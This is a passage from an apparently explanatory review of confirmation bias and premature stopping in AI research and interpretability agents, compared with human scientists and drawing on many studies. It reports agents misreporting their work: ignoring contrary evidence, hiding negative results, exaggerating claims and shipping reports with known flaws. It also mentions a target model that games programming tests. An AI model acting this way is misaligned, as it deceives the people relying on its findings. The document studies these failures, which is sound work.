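In one of these cases, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro generated its own data, found that no model could classify it with more than 85% accuracy, and concluded that its hypothesis was refuted. The agent said it was plausible that its data was harder than real data, but then dismissed this possibility with arguments that didn't address the problem, even though an earlier version of its data had allowed 100% accuracy. The agent protected a negative conclusion, so this was not simply a preference for exciting results.

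Several related patterns were also common:

- In 61% of runs, the agent mentioned evidence against its conclusion and then ignored it in the final version.
- In 45%, it chose a hypothesis that its experiment could not have refuted.
- In 23%, it stayed within a narrow set of hypotheses.
- In 20%, it persisted with an approach that had reached a dead end.

An agent that studied heating and cooling systems ignored evidence against its headline finding. It reported that a simple forecasting model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the network had barely learned anything, and explained under 8% of the variation in the data. The agent noticed this in its review and called the finding "uninterpretable", but it didn't retrain the network or remove the claim from the abstract.

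These rates are probably too high. Fei and colleagues told the judge to find 25 to 40 separate issues in most runs. An automatic check rejected reports with too few and required at least five more issues in the next attempt. The judge assigned an average of 16 failure patterns to each run, which suggests a low threshold for some of them.

In a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed fairly well with human experts, with a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Fei and colleagues report this figure for all 45 patterns together, not for confirmation bias alone, and they treat the findings about narrow hypotheses and dead ends as less certain. They also had no human comparison group. A judge given the same instructions and the notebooks and drafts from 800 human research projects might find confirmation bias in a third of those too.

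### People and agents compared

The clearest similarity is that Wason's students and the language models both favoured test inputs that fit their current guess. People seem to learn more when they choose the tests themselves. Samiei and colleagues had a second group of adults watch the first group's tests and results. Under the AND rule, 45% of the watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests.

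A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% succeeded. Choosing tests therefore helped people only when they saw the results of those tests. The models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, and overall neither did Haklay and colleagues' circuit-explaining agent.

Agents seem to differ most from scientists in how they respond to results. The molecular biologists whom Fugelsang and colleagues studied tended to blame the method for a surprising result until it recurred. The agents in the AutoResearch audit often accepted an objection but kept their conclusion, and often didn't try to explain the objection away. In 83% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its report and delivered the report without fixing it. Nobody seems to have measured how agents respond when the same unexpected result recurs, so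 there is no comparable data on whether they change their minds as the biologists did.

People and models also differ in how they lose track of evidence. People can remember results as more favourable to their theory than they were, but a model playing the number game has every earlier guess, test and result in its prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues removed the thinking models' earlier reasoning between rounds, so these models could see what they had tested but not why. In longer investigations, agents do forget earlier findings, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's did, but this favours recent evidence rather than a preferred theory.

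The motives of people and language models are harder to compare. Like Wason's students, a language model has nothing to gain from its first guess being right, so one-sided testing doesn't require a motive. Fei and colleagues found exaggerated claims or hidden negative results in 78% of runs. In a person, that would suggest a wish to impress, but an agent might do it because it has learned to imitate the confident tone of published papers. Their audit was not designed to determine why.

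People also get more help from others. Wason corrected the students, and colleagues questioned the biologists. The agents in the AutoResearch audit had no such help, and, as Fei and colleagues point out, nothing required them to revise the report after a critical review. Comparing a lone agent with a scientist in a laboratory therefore partly measures the value of having colleagues.

A fair comparison would give people and agents the same networks and tools. The MAIA study came close, because Rott Shaham and colleagues also had eight human experts investigate vision neurons with MAIA's tools. The experts used a median of 7 interactions and a maximum of 39, and MAIA's descriptions were comparable in quality to theirs.

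Nobody scored the experts' choice of tests, so it is unknown whether they tested more evenly than MAIA or what they did when a result contradicted their idea. An expert studying a "dog OR car" neuron could have used seven interactions to test seven breeds of dog, or two dogs and five other things, and the interaction count would be the same. If the experts also tested mostly dogs, MAIA's one-sided testing may be a pattern it shares with skilled people, or a reasonable way to use slow and unreliable image tools. If they routinely tried cars and horses, MAIA could have done the same with its tools but did not.

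## When should an agent stop, and do agents stop too soon?

An agent should run another experiment while

P(the result changes its answer) × value of the change > cost of the experiment.

Suppose an agent has settled on the label "dog" for a neuron, and correcting a wrong label is worth running 100 tests. Another test is then worthwhile if it has at least a 1% chance of showing that the label is wrong. If the agent sees a 10% chance that the neuron also responds to cars, it should test a picture of a parked car, because that chance is ten times the threshold. Another ordinary dog can't change the answer, so it isn't worth testing. A random picture without a dog is a borderline case. If there is a 20% chance that the neuron responds to something besides dogs, and that thing appears in 5% of such pictures, the test has a 1% chance of revealing the error, which is just enough to justify running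 it.

This rule differs from expected information gain because a result can make the agent more confident in "dog" without changing the label. The rule also considers only the next test. If the agent's image generator is unreliable, the agent may want to see high activations on two car images before it gives up "dog". No single test can then change its answer, so the agent has to treat the pair as one experiment and count it as two tests.

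### When every test agreed

An agent that stops because every test agreed with its hypothesis has little evidence for it if those tests could not have failed. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 was looking for the feature of the language model Gemma-2-9B that best represents cats. On a sentence about a cat on a windowsill, one feature had an activation of 32.92 and another 30.96. Opus 5 then tried the phrase "Copycat killer". The first feature rose to 44.00 and the second fell to 1.27, which showed that the first was detecting the letters "cat". More sentences like the one about the windowsill would not have revealed this.

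More dog pictures can't distinguish "dog" from "dog OR car" either, and random pictures without dogs do so only slowly. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, 5.3% of the pictures without dogs activate a "dog OR car" neuron. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, 20 low activations in a row on random pictures without dogs raise the probability of "dog" to 75%, and about 55 raise it to 95%.

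Stopping when beliefs stop changing has the same weakness. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) tests this rule in a system that checks research claims. In 36 of 40 runs, the reply to the system's first round of questions contained no new information, so its beliefs didn't change and it stopped. In 77.5% of runs, over 30% of the claims were still unresolved at the end. Always running three rounds was no better, leaving that many claims unresolved in 85% of runs, because the extra rounds went over the same evidence.

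### How many tests are enough?

The corrupted intervals in FIND, a benchmark of planted functions, show how much the choice of tests matters. Suppose an interval of length 10 lies somewhere between −128 and 128. A random point misses it with probability 246/256, so n random points all miss it with probability (246/256)ⁿ. At least one of 20 random points hits it about 55% of the time, and an agent needs 76 random points to reach 95%. But 26 evenly spaced points always hit it, because the gaps between them are shorter than the interval.

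| Length of interval | Chance that 20 random points hit it | Random points needed for 95% | Evenly spaced points that always hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 152 | 52 |
| 10 | 55% | 76 | 26 |
| 20 | 80% | 37 | 13 |

FIND's finite intervals are 5 to 20 units long, so at least one of 52 evenly spaced points would fall inside any of them. GPT-4 could test that many values in one call, and it tested 101 in the run described earlier. Such a sweep takes almost no extra effort, so an agent that knows an interval may be corrupted but answers without running one has stopped too soon. Schwettmann and colleagues report that their agents can miss small corruptions.

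An agent can sample a point inside the interval and still not notice anything unusual. FIND fills the interval with values close to the function's average, which look normal if the function is nearly flat. Evenly spaced points can also mislead. If the function is a sine wave whose period equals the spacing, every point returns the same value and the function looks constant. Adding a few random points would expose the variation.

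An agent can't space its tests evenly over words or pictures, so it usually has to sample them. If n random tests produce no exceptions, the exception rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, an estimate known as the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. After 20 tests without an exception, the rate could still be as high as 15%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 tests.

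The limit applies only to the kind of input the agent sampled. If 60 random dog pictures all produce high activations, the neuron probably ignores fewer than 5% of dogs, but it could still respond to every car. The tests also have to be random, and 60 pictures of labradors on lawns are not a random sample of dogs. Rare exceptions can also matter a great deal. An agent would need about 30,000 random prompts to rule out a hidden behaviour that appears in one prompt out of 10,000.

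### How runs end in practice

Interpretability agents often let the language model decide when to stop, and the run ends when the model writes a final answer. On average, GPT-4 stopped after about four calls in FIND, and Haklay and colleagues' agent stopped after 4.5 rounds. Neither agent had to show that it had tested alternative hypotheses.

A fixed budget leaves less of this decision to the model. *From Input to Output*, for example, sets the number of rounds before the evaluation begins. This makes compute use predictable and runs easier to compare, but a budget that suits an obvious feature may be too small for an obscure one. A budget can also be larger than necessary. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, three fixed rounds used 19.5 model calls per run, compared with 8.3 under the belief rule, and the results were no better.

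The third option is an explicit criterion that the agent must meet before answering. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) compares two criteria for a language model that writes programs to explain example inputs and outputs, with up to 16 attempts per task. Stopping at the first program that fitted every example saved 73% of the attempts but solved 10.3 fewer tasks. Stopping only after finding two programs that fitted every example but predicted different outputs for the test case saved some attempts without losing accuracy.

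An interpretability agent could similarly look for a second label that fits all its results but implies a different outcome for some untested input. If it finds one, that input is the obvious one to test next. The agent has an advantage over the program writer because it can usually run the disputed input.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) uses a stricter criterion, under which an agent can finish only if it links every claim in its answer to recorded evidence from which a program can recompute the claimed value. Agents gave premature, unsupported answers in 0 of 66 cases under this rule and in 40 of 66 under a simpler controller. They completed about as many tasks with proper support, 97 of 132 under the rule and 92 under the simpler controller. But the rule checks only whether the evidence supports the answer, so an agent with a dozen dog pictures could show that a neuron responds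 to dogs and stop there, even if the neuron also responds to cars.

### Early commitment in other tasks

In 76.5% of runs on the SeekBench benchmark, as cited in *DoGBench* (2026), search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence. These agents were searching for facts, so the result applies only by analogy to agents that experiment on neural networks. The same is true of the next two studies.

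*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) gave a language model 50 arithmetic questions that it could not answer itself. It had to pass each one to helper A, which was right 60% of the time, or helper B, which was right 50%. The model didn't know these rates, but before each choice it saw how often it had used each helper and how often each had been right. The prompt warned that a helper with few attempts might be underexplored.

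The researchers ran this 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three tended to settle on one helper within a few rounds and use it almost exclusively, and in many runs it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others. Some mistakes were unavoidable, because even if an agent split 50 questions evenly between the helpers, the better one would have the better record only about three quarters of the time. But an agent that stops using a helper also stops collecting the evidence that could show it chose wrongly. Suppose it tries each helper once and then always picks the one with the better record. There is a 20% chance that A fails and B succeeds, in which case the agent never tries A again.

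A standard algorithm avoids this by giving little-used helpers a bonus. It picks the helper with the highest value of

success rate + √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times it has used that helper. After 20 rounds, a helper with one success in two attempts scores 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72, while one with 11 successes in 18 scores 0.61 + 0.41 = 1.02. The algorithm therefore goes back to the first.

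Choi and colleagues also tested the Qwen model with helpers that succeeded 60% and 40% of the time. The model ended up mostly using the worse helper in 50% of runs, no better than chance. Putting the formula in the prompt reduced this to 23.3%, and supplying the calculated scores reduced it to zero.

Exploring in this game means sending some questions to the worse helper, which is more likely to answer them wrong. An interpretability agent has less reason to commit early, because testing a car usually takes no more work than testing another dog.

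The title of the other study, *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, June 2026), suggests more direct evidence. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that it had to answer by searching for documents. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that represents what the model has processed so far, and they measured how similar the ten states for each question were. When the states were more similar, the runs tended to vary less in length (correlation −0.35).

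Much of the link between hidden states and the variation probably reflects the text retrieved in each run. The similarity of that text predicted the variation better (a correlation of −0.63), and controlling for it nearly eliminated the link with hidden states. That link was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

Convergence doesn't show that the model settled too soon, since ten runs can agree because the evidence is clear. Mehta and Datta found no significant difference in similarity between questions the model got right and questions it consistently got wrong. They conclude that their measure detects stability, not correctness, and acknowledge that they never directly saw a run reject a correction.

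Even the comparison of right and wrong answers is uncertain, because the marking may have been too strict. In all ten runs, the same 23 questions were marked wrong, which would limit accuracy to 77%. But in the prompt experiment, which used a corrected marking rule, the same model scored 92% on 100 questions from the same dataset. Telling the model there to commit to a strategy made run lengths 28% less variable than a neutral instruction of the same length did, but it didn't improve accuracy.

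### Training a model to recognise enough evidence

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu et al., 2025) treats stopping as something a model can learn. The objective is to maximise the expected value of γᵗ · r, where t is the step at which the model stops, r is the quality of its answer, and γ is a discount for delay. Suppose one more question would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from 60% to 70%. If γ is 0.95, asking it is worth 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, which is more than the 0.60 from answering now, so the model should ask. If γ is 0.80, asking is worth only 0.56, so the model should answer now.

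The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate conversations between doctors and patients, and had another model attempt a diagnosis after each question. They looked for a single question and answer that raised the success rate by at least 50%, and labelled the conversation up to that point "stop". Then they replaced the last question and answer with less useful ones, so that the success rate fell below 30%, and labelled that version "continue". Both versions have the same number of questions, so a model can't learn to tell them apart by counting. Each version also included a written reason for the decision.

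For a "dog OR car" neuron, a similar pair would be two transcripts that differ only in their last test. In one, the agent tests a parked car and discovers the second concept. In the other, it tests another dog.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on these pairs. In three example conversations, the untrained model rarely chose to stop, however much information it had. After ordinary fine-tuning, it became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. After training on the pairs, it was most likely to stop just after the decisive answer. CaRT also improved success on contest mathematics, where the model had to decide when to stop thinking. CaRT's advantage shrank on dermatology cases, which the training set didn't cover, but the other two models did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

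The trained model was still far from reliable. On a set of paired conversations, the full method chose correctly between stopping and continuing 66% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A version without the written reasons scored 85%, though the researchers suspect that it overfitted to this kind of conversation.

The method also needs an answer key, because measuring the success rate required knowing the correct diagnosis. Interpretability agents could be trained on planted targets, which would supply a key that real neurons lack. CaRT also trains a model only to decide when to stop asking questions, so it wouldn't help an agent whose ideas for tests never include a car.

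### Testing on after the answer is settled

Continuing too long wastes tests and can make an answer worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, for example, found a correct explanation and then refined it into a poorer one. A related problem is continuing to use a source of evidence that has stopped being useful. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, using a search tool that they could set to return irrelevant paragraphs.

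The models whose judgements the researchers recorded called the broken tool's results useless at least 97% of the time, yet most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, but then answered only one of those questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right (40%).

When the smaller models were told they had eight actions, they answered, but usually on the eighth. When the limit was sixteen, they answered on the sixteenth instead and were no more accurate. To test whether evidence influenced stopping, Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step. A model that acts on its judgements should stop more often after a series of only useless results than after a series that included a useful one. None of the four open models they ran without help did so. Claude Sonnet 5 did to some extent, but it still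 used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where a rule of stopping after five useless results would have made it answer.

The same model could also make the opposite mistake and stop too soon. With a broken tool, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions when it wrote out its reasoning first, and on 11% when it didn't. When the tool recovered after two failures, the model had already answered 47% of the questions before seeing a real result. Reasoning made it stop earlier without making it more responsive to the evidence.

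### Do agents stop too soon when they study networks?

The medical, search and delegation studies show that language models often misjudge when to stop, but those models weren't designing experiments on a neural network. The most direct evidence on 2026 models comes from Tan and colleagues, who gave ten agents 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, such as cats or Portuguese text. In each task, the agent had to find the feature that best matched a concept among the 131,072 features of one layer of Gemma-2-9B. It could test up to 64 texts per call and stop whenever it chose, up to a limit of one hour.

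The overall score averages how prominently the chosen feature responds to the concept, how well it separates the concept from similar texts, and how strongly it can push the model's output towards the concept. Features chosen by human experts scored 85.6.

| Agent | Score | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 20.7 |
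| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 5.3 |

Across all ten agents, the correlation between number of calls and score is close to zero, so a short run is poor evidence of premature stopping. Because the agents also differ in skill, the correlation doesn't show that another test would have been useless to any particular agent.

According to the search records, Claude Sonnet 5 had the experts' feature on its list of candidates in 21 of its 60 runs but answered without testing it directly. Claude Opus 5 did this in only five runs. One call can compare several candidates, so testing the feature would have taken little extra work. These counts are the closest thing to a published measure of premature stopping by an interpretability agent, but the lists could be long, and Sonnet 5 could not have known which candidate the experts had chosen.

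Testing the experts' feature didn't make Opus 5 much more likely to choose it. Opus 5 submitted it in 25 runs and Sonnet 5 in 24. In another 27 runs, Opus 5 tested it but chose a different feature. Choosing a different feature wasn't always a mistake. For property listings, the feature that agents chose most often pushed the model's output towards the concept much more strongly than the experts' feature did.

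Some failures had little to do with the number of tests. In one run, Opus 5 compared a feature's responses to the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English, which was a good way to check whether the feature was specific to Portuguese. The feature responded more strongly to English (4.50) than to Portuguese (3.81), but Opus 5 submitted it anyway.

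## Why do agents behave this way?

When Claude Opus 5 submitted its answer about the Portuguese feature, it already had a result that counted against that answer. An agent that doesn't act on such a result might be following its instructions, sticking to a guess already in its transcript, or failing to notice something it wasn't looking for. The transcript alone rarely shows which explanation is right, so testing each one requires an experiment that changes only one thing.

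### The instructions

MAIA's 2024 prompt contains a rule that could produce confirmation bias by itself: "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." Suppose MAIA's hypothesis is that a neuron responds to dogs, and its dog pictures have scored about 0.8. A picture of a dog without a leash then scores 0.1. This result refutes the hypothesis, but under the rule MAIA should keep it, because 0.1 is lower than 0.8. The rule would also exclude a parked car that scores 0.7, even though the neuron clearly responds to it.

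Two other parts of the set-up favour a narrow answer. The prompt asks for a very specific description, such as "dogs running on the grass" rather than just "dog". When activations are below a threshold, MAIA's logging tool can add a reminder to keep experimenting, which disappears once an activation is high enough. This fits the underwater scene, where MAIA stopped after generating a picture that scored higher than every exemplar, though MAIA's designers don't discuss the reminder as a possible cause.

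The same prompt also includes good advice to list several hypotheses, test all of them, and continue until each one is proved or disproved. This doesn't cancel the rule, because an agent could test every hypothesis and still disregard every low result. But MAIA may not have followed the rule literally. The prompt for the dog-breed task contained the same rule, and MAIA often tested all four breeds in different settings on that task. That prompt also included a list of what would count against a neuron and an instruction to lean towards rejecting it when unsure.

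Under the shorter prompt in *AnyBottle* (October 2026), the agent should update its hypotheses after seeing results and stop "when confident". This prompt omits both MAIA's condition about higher activations and its demand to test every hypothesis, so comparing the two prompts would not show which omission mattered. A better experiment would use four prompts, one for each combination of including or omitting the condition and the demand. It should include planted leash neurons, because only a low activation can refute "dog" there. If the condition is the cause, removing it should help most on those neurons.

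Bad instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Jhaveri and colleagues' number game had no such instructions and still ran mostly positive tests.

### The agent's own history

A language model writes each step by continuing the text so far, so an early guess becomes part of the input for later steps. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested whether seeing an earlier answer makes a model keep it. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it either no advice or advice supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when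 it was visible.

Some of this difference is reasonable. Without advice, a model that can see its first answer has no reason to change it, and Gemma never did. A model that can't see its answer has to choose again and will sometimes choose differently by chance. But seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it, even though the answer contained no new information about the city.

The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. If a model is 70% sure of one of two latitudes, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other, the model's confidence should fall to 50% under Bayes' rule. The models' confidence tended to fall further than Bayes' rule justified. An agent could therefore keep a guess too long when working alone and give it up too easily when someone objects. Interpretability agents mostly receive numbers rather than objections, so keeping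 a guess too long is probably the bigger problem for them.

The history also contains past results, which can narrow an agent's tests in a different way. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a small number of experiments to run in chemistry and biology. In one task, the model looked for the best of 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a reaction. It could test 50 of them, five at a time, and the results came from a table of real measurements.

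The models kept choosing combinations close to ones they had already tried. Akke and colleagues measured this by counting how many components differed between two combinations. With reasoning switched on, the models stayed closer to their past experiments than five of the six statistical strategies did. The exception was a strategy that changes one component of the best combination so far.

The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but a stronger intention to explore did not reliably come with more exploration. The correlation between the two was indistinguishable from zero on two measures of exploration and weakly positive on a third.

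To test whether the history was responsible, Akke and colleagues gave the models a statistical tool that estimated the result of each possible experiment and how uncertain that estimate was. They then removed the list of past results from the prompt, so the models could learn from the data only through the tool. After this change, the models chose uncertain experiments about as often as Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that explores by design. Their choices also matched their stated intentions better, but their final results didn't clearly improve. The tool also recommended experiments, so some of the extra exploration may have come from its recommendations.

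This wasn't stubbornness about an early belief. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change of mind, because it would already have made that change. If b is its current belief and b′ its next one, then

E[b′ − b | b] = 0.

Akke and colleagues estimated beliefs from the reasoning traces and checked whether the strength of a belief predicted how it would change. Strong beliefs tended to weaken, which means that the models overreacted to new data. If the models had been entrenching themselves, strong beliefs would have tended to grow stronger. An interpretability agent that has seen 15 pictures of dogs might therefore generate another dog because its context contains dogs, not because it is especially attached to the "dog" hypothesis.

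Researchers could separate the effect of a model's earlier guess from the effect of its results by giving it the same twenty results from tests on dogs with the guess left in, removed or replaced by a different one. They would then ask the model for its next test. If only the results matter, it should propose another dog in all three cases, but if the guess matters, the proposed test should change with it.

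### Results that agents see but don't use

Agents don't always use a result that is in their context. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (April 2026) left complete solutions where agents could find them during ordinary computer tasks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. Agents found the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%, even though their prompt included an instruction to investigate every file they found.

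The gap was wider in AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars. The help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw this page in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. A third set of tasks involved fixing software bugs. There, the model used the solution file in 8% of runs when it was named "SOLUTION" and in 7% when it was named "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST".

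To check whether the agents suspected a trap, the researchers had another model read their reasoning after each discovery, and it found no cases of suspicion. When gpt-oss-120b ignored the solution file on Terminal-Bench, it never mentioned the file in half of cases, and in 45% it mentioned the file and moved on. An explicit instruction to find and run the file worked in 95% of runs, so the model could use the solution when asked. But the judging model could read only written reasoning, so training may have taught the agents to leave answer keys alone without comment.

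These agents ignored the solution even though it would have helped them and didn't contradict any hypothesis they held, so ignoring decisive information isn't enough to show confirmation bias. An agent may instead be reading only what it asked for. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could add an unexpected result to an experiment's output, sometimes supporting the agent's guess and sometimes contradicting it. A biased agent would use the supporting results more often, while an agent that reads only what it asked for would miss both kinds equally often.

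AuditBench has examples closer to interpretability, from an investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5. One target model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but agents took it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A tool showed agents features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, and they responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

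In both cases the agent had useful evidence but didn't reach the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy, while finding the right one among many possibilities is hard. In one test of the tools without the agent, they showed Claude Haiku 4.5 all of a tool's output in one prompt and had it make ten guesses. This removes the long investigation but keeps the model the same. If the model succeeds there but fails as an agent with the same evidence, something about the investigation caused the failure. The comparison isn't exact, though, because they used fixed prompts instead of the outputs the agent itself had collected.

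### First guesses and prior knowledge

Agents in FIND often began with common words such as "apple" and "dog", and a poor starting point can narrow every test that follows. Sheshadri and colleagues supplied a starting point by letting the investigator read summaries of conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, had held with the target. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them. In half of these runs, the investigator used its questions to test Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised.

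The investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with conversation alone, but in only 37 with the summaries. For another behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, the summaries raised the count from 17 to 41. The ideas in the summaries changed where the investigator looked, so they helped only when they pointed towards the planted behaviour.

Knowing what is usually true can have a similar effect. In the chemistry tasks, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand that gave the best results. When GPT-5.4 saw the name of one protein, it chose too many aromatic amino acids, which did worse on average. Akke and colleagues measured the influence of such knowledge by hiding it. One version of each task used real names, another used generic labels with chemical descriptions, and a third replaced the chemistry with everyday things such as cars and trees.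 Knowing the chemistry gained the models about one round of experiments on average, but the uncertainty range ran from a slight loss to a gain of two and a half rounds. The models overreacted to new data in all three versions, so familiar names didn't cause that problem.

Haklay and colleagues' agent may also have relied on its memory of published circuits. MAIA's planted neurons could be used to test the effect of prior expectations without that complication. Some respond to either of two related concepts ("dog OR horse", "truck OR train"), and others to either of two unrelated ones ("skirt OR water", "stairs OR fruit"). Researchers could give an agent exemplars of both concepts and vary which it sees first. If prior expectations cause the agent to miss a concept, it should drop the second one more often when the pair is unrelated. If its first guess is the cause, the order should matter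 for both kinds of pair.

### Unreliable tools

If an image generator adds dogs that the prompt didn't ask for, an agent has good reason to doubt a counterexample made with it. When MAIA's designers replaced its image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, with the better DALL-E 3, MAIA's labels improved on two of three networks. On one of the two, ResNet-152, the average activation for pictures generated from MAIA's labels rose from 3.56 to 4.64. This shows that better tools can help, but it doesn't show that MAIA chose its tests differently.

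Misleading tools also lowered the investigator's success rate in AuditBench. One tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the altered target often admitted to faults it didn't have. The investigator succeeded in 22.3% of runs with this tool, compared with 35.5% with conversation alone in the revised paper.

Even reliable tools can change what an agent notices. When Engländer and colleagues added a file editor to agents that had only a command line, the agents solved more of the bug-fixing tasks but used fewer of the solutions they found. The researchers suspect the agents went straight to editing instead of examining their environment.

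Models tested one-sidedly in the number game even though the feedback was exact, so faulty results aren't necessary for this behavior. To measure how much faulty results contribute, researchers could start with planted neurons and a stock of checked pictures, so that every result is correct. They could then corrupt 5% or 20% of the results and tell the agent the rate. A sensible agent would repeat tests with surprising results more often as the error rate rose. If an agent still dismissed counterexamples when the rate was zero, faulty results couldn't be the cause.

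### Rewards for a finished answer

Training that discounts the reward for delay, as CaRT does, could teach an agent to stop early. Suppose the agent's first idea is right on 90% of training tasks, and two more rounds of testing would raise that to 98%. With a 5% discount per round, the expected reward is about 0.88 for testing further and 0.90 for answering immediately, so training would favour answering immediately. The agent might carry this habit over to neurons where its first idea is usually wrong.

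This explanation is conjecture, because no published study appears to have varied such a reward and measured how an interpretability agent tests its hypotheses. The nearest evidence comes from Engländer and colleagues, who trained copies of the model Command A Reasoning on successful runs from different tasks. They trained one copy only on AppWorld and another on a broader range of command-line tasks.

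On AppWorld with solutions planted, the narrowly trained copy solved 44% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 35% for the other copy. But over ten attempts, the narrowly trained copy used the planted solution at least once on only 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the other. Training can therefore make an agent more successful but less responsive to the unexpected. Both copies learned from successful runs, however, so rewarding success can't explain the difference between them.

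Engländer and colleagues offer a different hypothesis, that tool outputs in the runs used for training nearly always fit the plan, so the model rarely has to notice a surprise. They tried three kinds of training meant to correct this, including one that removed files partway through a task and later put them back. None made agents use the solutions more often.

A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same planted neurons. One copy would be rewarded only for the correct label, and the other would also earn some reward for ruling out a plausible alternative. If agents stop early because training rewards the finished answer, the first copy should answer earlier as training continues, with more alternatives not yet ruled out. Giving both copies the same prompt and tools would rule those out as explanations.

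### Bias or limited ability?

Akke and colleagues argue that their models meant to explore and tried to, but couldn't identify the most informative experiments. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the measures of exploration. Giving them an estimate of uncertainty helped, but only partly. On this view, an agent keeps testing dogs because it doesn't know what else would be worth testing, not because it is protecting its hypothesis.

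In other tasks, instructions did help. In Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, prompts that encouraged counterexamples led the thinking models to run more negative tests and find more rules. On Terminal-Bench, telling agents to explore and investigate every file raised the use of planted solutions from 23% to 37%. These agents had some ability that they didn't use until prompted, so lack of ability can't fully explain their behavior.

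The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. Once a model decides to test a triple that breaks the rule "increasing by two", it can use almost any triple. But choosing the most informative of 1,728 chemical combinations takes a difficult calculation. A "dog OR car" neuron involves both kinds of problem. Any agent can generate a picture without a dog, so one that never does seems to be acting out of habit, but thinking of cars takes a good search.

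Researchers could distinguish bias from an inability to judge which tests are informative by giving the agent a fixed menu of ten pictures, including several dogs, a horse and a parked car. The agent then wouldn't have to think of tests itself. They would present "dog" as the agent's own guess, as another agent's guess, or as one of several possibilities. A biased agent would choose dogs mainly when the guess was its own. An agent that can't judge which test is informative would choose badly in all three cases. An agent that chose the car or the horse every time would be able to recognize an informative test but have trouble thinking of one.

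If limited ability is the main problem, stronger models should test their hypotheses better without special prompts, even when their first guess is wrong. If bias is the main problem, stronger models may still score higher because their first guesses are better. But when a first guess is wrong, they should neglect counterexamples about as often as weaker models do, though perhaps with more convincing explanations for doing so.

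The evidence is mixed. In the number game with thinking mode on, moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B nearly doubled success but hardly changed the I:C ratio, which fits the bias view better than the ability view. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 18% of the runs where it saw one at the lowest reasoning setting, and in 46% of such runs at the highest, which fits the ability view. But in the chemistry tasks, reasoning kept models closer to the experiments they had already run. A fair comparison of weaker and stronger models would use only targets on which each model's first guess is wrong, because otherwise better guessing could be mistaken for better testing.

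## What reduces the problem, and by how much?

The best-measured remedy is to change the instructions for choosing tests. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two sets of instructions in their number game, both adapted from studies of people doing Wason's task.

The first, think-in-opposites, comes from a 2023 study by Erika Branchini, Roberto Burro and Ivana Bianchi, who report that training people to think in opposites helps them falsify their guesses. The model picks one property of the last triple it tested and builds a new triple with the opposite property. In the game where the hidden rule was "all even", the model guessed that the second and third numbers were equal, and its last test was 4, 6, 6. Making those two numbers unequal could give 4, 6, 8, which fits the hidden rule and refutes the guess.

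The dual-goal instructions come from a 2006 study by Maggie Gale and Linden Ball. The player looks for two rules at once, one for "DAX" triples, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which don't. After each test the player hears "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. A positive test of the MED rule is a negative test of the DAX rule, so even a player who prefers positive tests may run both kinds of test on the DAX rule.

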